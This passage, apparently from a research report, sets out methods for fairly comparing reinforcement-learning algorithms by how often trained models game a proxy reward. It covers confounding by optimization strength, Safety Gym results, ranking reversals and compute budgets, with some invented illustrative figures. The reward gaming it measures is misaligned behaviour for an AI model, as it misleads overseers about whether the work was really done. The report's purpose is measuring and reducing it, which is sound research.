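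Dropping runs that collapsed or failed to learn carries the same risk, because the algorithm affects which runs fail. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of the 75 experimental studies they checked in three leading political science journals, 35 had selected or adjusted their data using a variable that the treatment could have changed.

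A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by turning the match into a stopping rule and counting every run. A developer could use a rule such as "Train B until its proxy reward reaches 0.8 or the budget runs out", and its gaming rate is an ordinary average over all its runs. Pearl notes that some direct effects are hard to measure in medicine because researchers would have to test the same patients both with and without the treatment. Labs have an advantage here because they can train the same starting model twice.

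### Splitting the gap

Let $G_A(s)$ and $G_B(s)$ be the two algorithms' gaming rates at strength $s$, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the strengths at which their runs ended. Then

$$G_B(s_B) - G_A(s_A) = \underbrace{G_B(s_B) - G_B(s_A)}_{\text{due to strength}} + \underbrace{G_B(s_A) - G_A(s_A)}_{\text{at equal strength}}.$$

When algorithm B optimizes harder than algorithm A, the difference between their final gaming rates has two parts. The first is how much B's rate rose after B passed the optimization strength at which A stopped. The second is the difference between B's rate and A's at that strength.

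In the made-up comparison at the start of this report, A finished with a proxy reward of 0.8 and a gaming rate of 30%, while B finished with 0.9 and 45%. B's middle checkpoint, which also had a proxy reward of 0.8, had a gaming rate of 29%. So the 15-point gap is the sum of $45 - 29 = 16$ points from B's stronger optimization and $29 - 30 = -1$ point at equal strength. B is worse as a default, but very slightly better than A at A's final strength.

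The split can change if the comparison uses B's final strength instead. Suppose the team trains A for longer, and A games 38% of the time at a proxy reward of 0.9. Strength then accounts for $38 - 30 = 8$ points, and the gap at equal strength is $45 - 38 = 7$. Pearl proves general forms of both splits and shows that they agree in linear models. Here they would agree if the two curves of gaming against strength were parallel. When the curves aren't parallel, a paper should report both splits.

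The measure of optimization strength matters at least as much. Suppose A's final policy and B's early checkpoint are both 12 nats from the reference model, and both algorithms trained for the same number of steps.

| Measure of strength | B's matching checkpoint | Due to strength | At equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Middle (29% gaming) | 16 points | −1 point |
| KL divergence | Early (13% gaming) | 32 points | −17 points |
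| Training steps | Final (45% gaming) | 0 points | 15 points |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

All three rows add up to 15. One supports the strength-only explanation, one makes B look much safer than A, and one makes A look safer than B.

Researchers can also compare the algorithms at a single strength they choose, such as 5 nats. This is simpler, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that effects of this kind don't capture the indirect part, which here is the share of the gap due to strength.

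### Reward and cost in Safety Gym

Safe RL research has reported safety and performance side by side for years. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each task has a reward for doing the job and a separate cost, by default one point for every time step with an unsafe interaction. Ray and colleagues report the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost over all of training.

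The constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost and raises the penalty's weight while the cost is over the limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new weight at every update. The table gives averages over 18 tasks with three seeds each, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
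|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, Ray and colleagues rank every algorithm that breaks the cost limit below every algorithm that keeps it, so PPO-Lagrangian beats CPO. They describe this as overturning an earlier result. But CPO earned more than three times as much reward, so the ranking doesn't show which algorithm is safer at equal reward. To find out, we would need the cost of an earlier CPO checkpoint that matched PPO-Lagrangian's reward of 0.24. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results don't show the best that each can do.

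The reward column is most useful for the six tasks with a four-legged robot. PPO-Lagrangian's excess cost there was only 0.02, which would look like a success if cost were the only measure. But its reward was 0.00, so it had learned almost nothing useful.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings up and down can have the same average over training as a steady one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate and overshoot the limit. They reduced this by making the penalty also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Comparing single checkpoints from such unstable algorithms might catch one run at a peak and the other in a trough.

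### Rankings that change with the amount of data

A fair comparison should also cover more than one training length. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared algorithms on Atari games after 100,000 interactions and in runs of up to 200 million frames. Three of them, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn a distribution of possible future rewards instead of just the average. Methods of this type had done best in long runs, so researchers who studied short runs used them as baselines and left out the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016.

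But after 100,000 interactions, the dueling network had a median score of 0.230, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. C51 scored 0.094, QRDQN 0.082 and IQN 0.053. The reported gain for DrQ, a newer method, was 82% over a distributional baseline, but Korkmaz calculates that it was only 11% over the dueling network.

The size of the dueling network's lead is less certain. C51 was slightly ahead when scores were averaged instead of compared by median (0.311 against 0.292), though that difference is within the noise. The short runs also used hyperparameters from DrQ, which builds on the dueling network, so they may have suited that network best.

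Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason to expect reversals. For a simplified kind of RL, the reward lost to imperfect play over $K$ episodes grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $I$ is the error that remains even with the best parameters. The first term is the price of learning and the second is the price of using too crude a model. Take a small model with $d = 10$ and $I = 0.1$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $I = 0.001$. If we ignore constant factors, the small model loses less for about the first 86,000 episodes, and the large one loses less after that.

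These results concern task performance, but they matter for safety comparisons because progress affects gaming. If A is ahead in proxy reward after 100 steps and B is ahead after 1,000, the part of their safety gap due to optimization strength will probably change sign. A could then look less safe in a short study and safer in a long one, even if both always game equally at equal strength.

### A procedure

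A comparison that answers both questions could go as follows.

1. Give both algorithms the same starting model, reward, prompts and judge. Before training, choose the levels of strength at which to compare them.
2. Tune each algorithm over the same number of settings, in ranges that suit it, and choose the best settings by the same rule.
3. Train the chosen settings again with new seeds, using the same seeds for both algorithms, and save checkpoints throughout.
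4. At each checkpoint, measure proxy reward, KL divergence, task performance and gaming on prompts that training didn't use.
5. Plot gaming against each of the other three, and compare the frontiers wherever both algorithms have data.
6. Report the total gap and the gap at equal strength, each with an interval.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a study of offline RL and imitation learning, is the best guide to how many settings to try when tuning each algorithm. Omi and colleagues tried up to about 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. On robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, the ranking settled before the best score did. They suggest 25 to 50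 settings as a practical compromise.

The third step uses new seeds because a search tends to select lucky runs. Omi and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the setting at the 95th percentile instead of the best one and retraining with five seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 configurations that differed in which training data they used or emphasized. Each configuration trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same GRPO recipe and the same 12 seeds. None gave a reproducible improvement over treating all the data equally.

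Checkpoints are already common in work on overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes measuring KL divergence and the proxy's accuracy every 50 steps, and trying six strengths of KL penalty for some models. Checkpoints can also stand in for shorter training runs, but only roughly if the learning rate decreases on a schedule, because the rate halfway through a long run is higher than the rate at the end of a run half as long.

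A confidence interval should be calculated with each training run as one unit, since checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Suppose five pairs of runs give gaps at equal strength of 3, −4, 1, −6 and 1 points. The average is −1, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 4, which is good evidence against a 15-point gap at equal strength. An interval from −20 to 18 would also count as "no significant difference", but it would be consistent with nearly every explanation.

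### When the plots disagree or don't overlap

If proxy reward and KL divergence lead to different conclusions, the comparison should rely mainly on the plot of gaming against task performance, because it doesn't require a measure of optimization strength. Two algorithms that pass through the same policies at different speeds trace the same curve. If their curves differ by more than the noise, speed alone can't explain the difference. The plot requires a measure of task performance that gaming can't inflate, such as hidden tests.

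Researchers can also test a measure of strength on one algorithm before using it to compare two. If the measure is good, runs of that algorithm with different KL penalties should fall on the same curve when outcomes are plotted against the measure. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, KL divergence passed this test, but proxy reward did not. Passing isn't enough, since KL was still misleading when they compared PPO with best-of-n.

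Suppose algorithm B games less than algorithm A at equal KL, but both game equally at equal task performance. This suggests that B moves farther from the reference model for the same amount of gaming, and that a developer faces the same trade-off between gaming and task performance with either algorithm.

Sometimes the curves don't overlap in the range that matters. The best remedy is to train the weaker algorithm for longer or with a lighter penalty. Extending its curve by eye is risky because gaming can rise abruptly. Without more training, the data can only give a range for the difference in gaming. In the original invented comparison, A stopped at a proxy reward of 0.8 with 30% gaming. If A's gaming rate doesn't fall with further optimization, it would be between 30% and 100% at a proxy reward of 0.9, where B's rate is 45%. At that level, B could therefore game anywhere from 15 percentage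 points more than A to 55 points less.

If A can't reach 0.9 at any setting, its safety advantage exists only at lower performance and doesn't help a developer who needs 0.9.

### What it would cost

The compute needed for a comparison depends mostly on the number of training runs. The estimates below are for comparing two algorithms and use the average GPU-hours from Deng and colleagues' programming runs. The small lab can run enough seeds to tell an algorithm that almost always finds an exploit from one that almost never does. The large lab can run enough to detect smaller differences.

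| | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 4 billion |
| Settings tried per algorithm | 8 | 25 |
| New seeds per algorithm | 7 | 20 |
| Training tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Total runs | 30 | 270 |
| GPU-hours per run | 13 | 49 |
| Total GPU-hours | 390 | 13,230 |
| Cost at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour | $780 | about $26,500 |

For comparison, Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours. Evaluating checkpoints takes much less compute than training. Ten checkpoints with 500 responses each would add 5,000 responses to a run, while Deng and colleagues' smaller models typically generated between 30,000 and 245,000 during training. Using a judge model or larger policies would require more compute.

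A lab with less money should still save checkpoints and log proxy reward and KL divergence, because these let it plot each run as a curve at little extra cost. It should also keep a short learning-rate search for each algorithm. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset, so a few extra seeds at one untested setting would be a poor use of the money.

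They also found a way to run fewer seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds, and averaging that quarter gave nearly the same ranking of algorithms as separate runs with new seeds. This shortcut is less suitable for measuring gaming, because a lab that picks the best quarter by proxy reward may mostly be picking runs in which the model found the exploit.

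Extra tasks are the easiest part of a comparison to cut, but the conclusion then has to be narrower. Ray and colleagues recommend six of their 18 tasks for researchers with little computing power, which takes about a fifth of the training steps. The algorithms ranked in the same order by excess cost on those six as on all 18, but CPO's reward rose from 0.78 to 1.02 times PPO's. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 from their 57 robot-control and navigation datasets, and 21 to 25% of those sets had a different winner from the full collection.

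When the budget covers only a few runs, it is often best to keep training with the algorithm that looks safer until its proxy reward matches the other's. If its gaming rate also rises to match, the original gap is no longer evidence that the algorithm resists gaming. If the rate stays low, more seeds are worth paying for.
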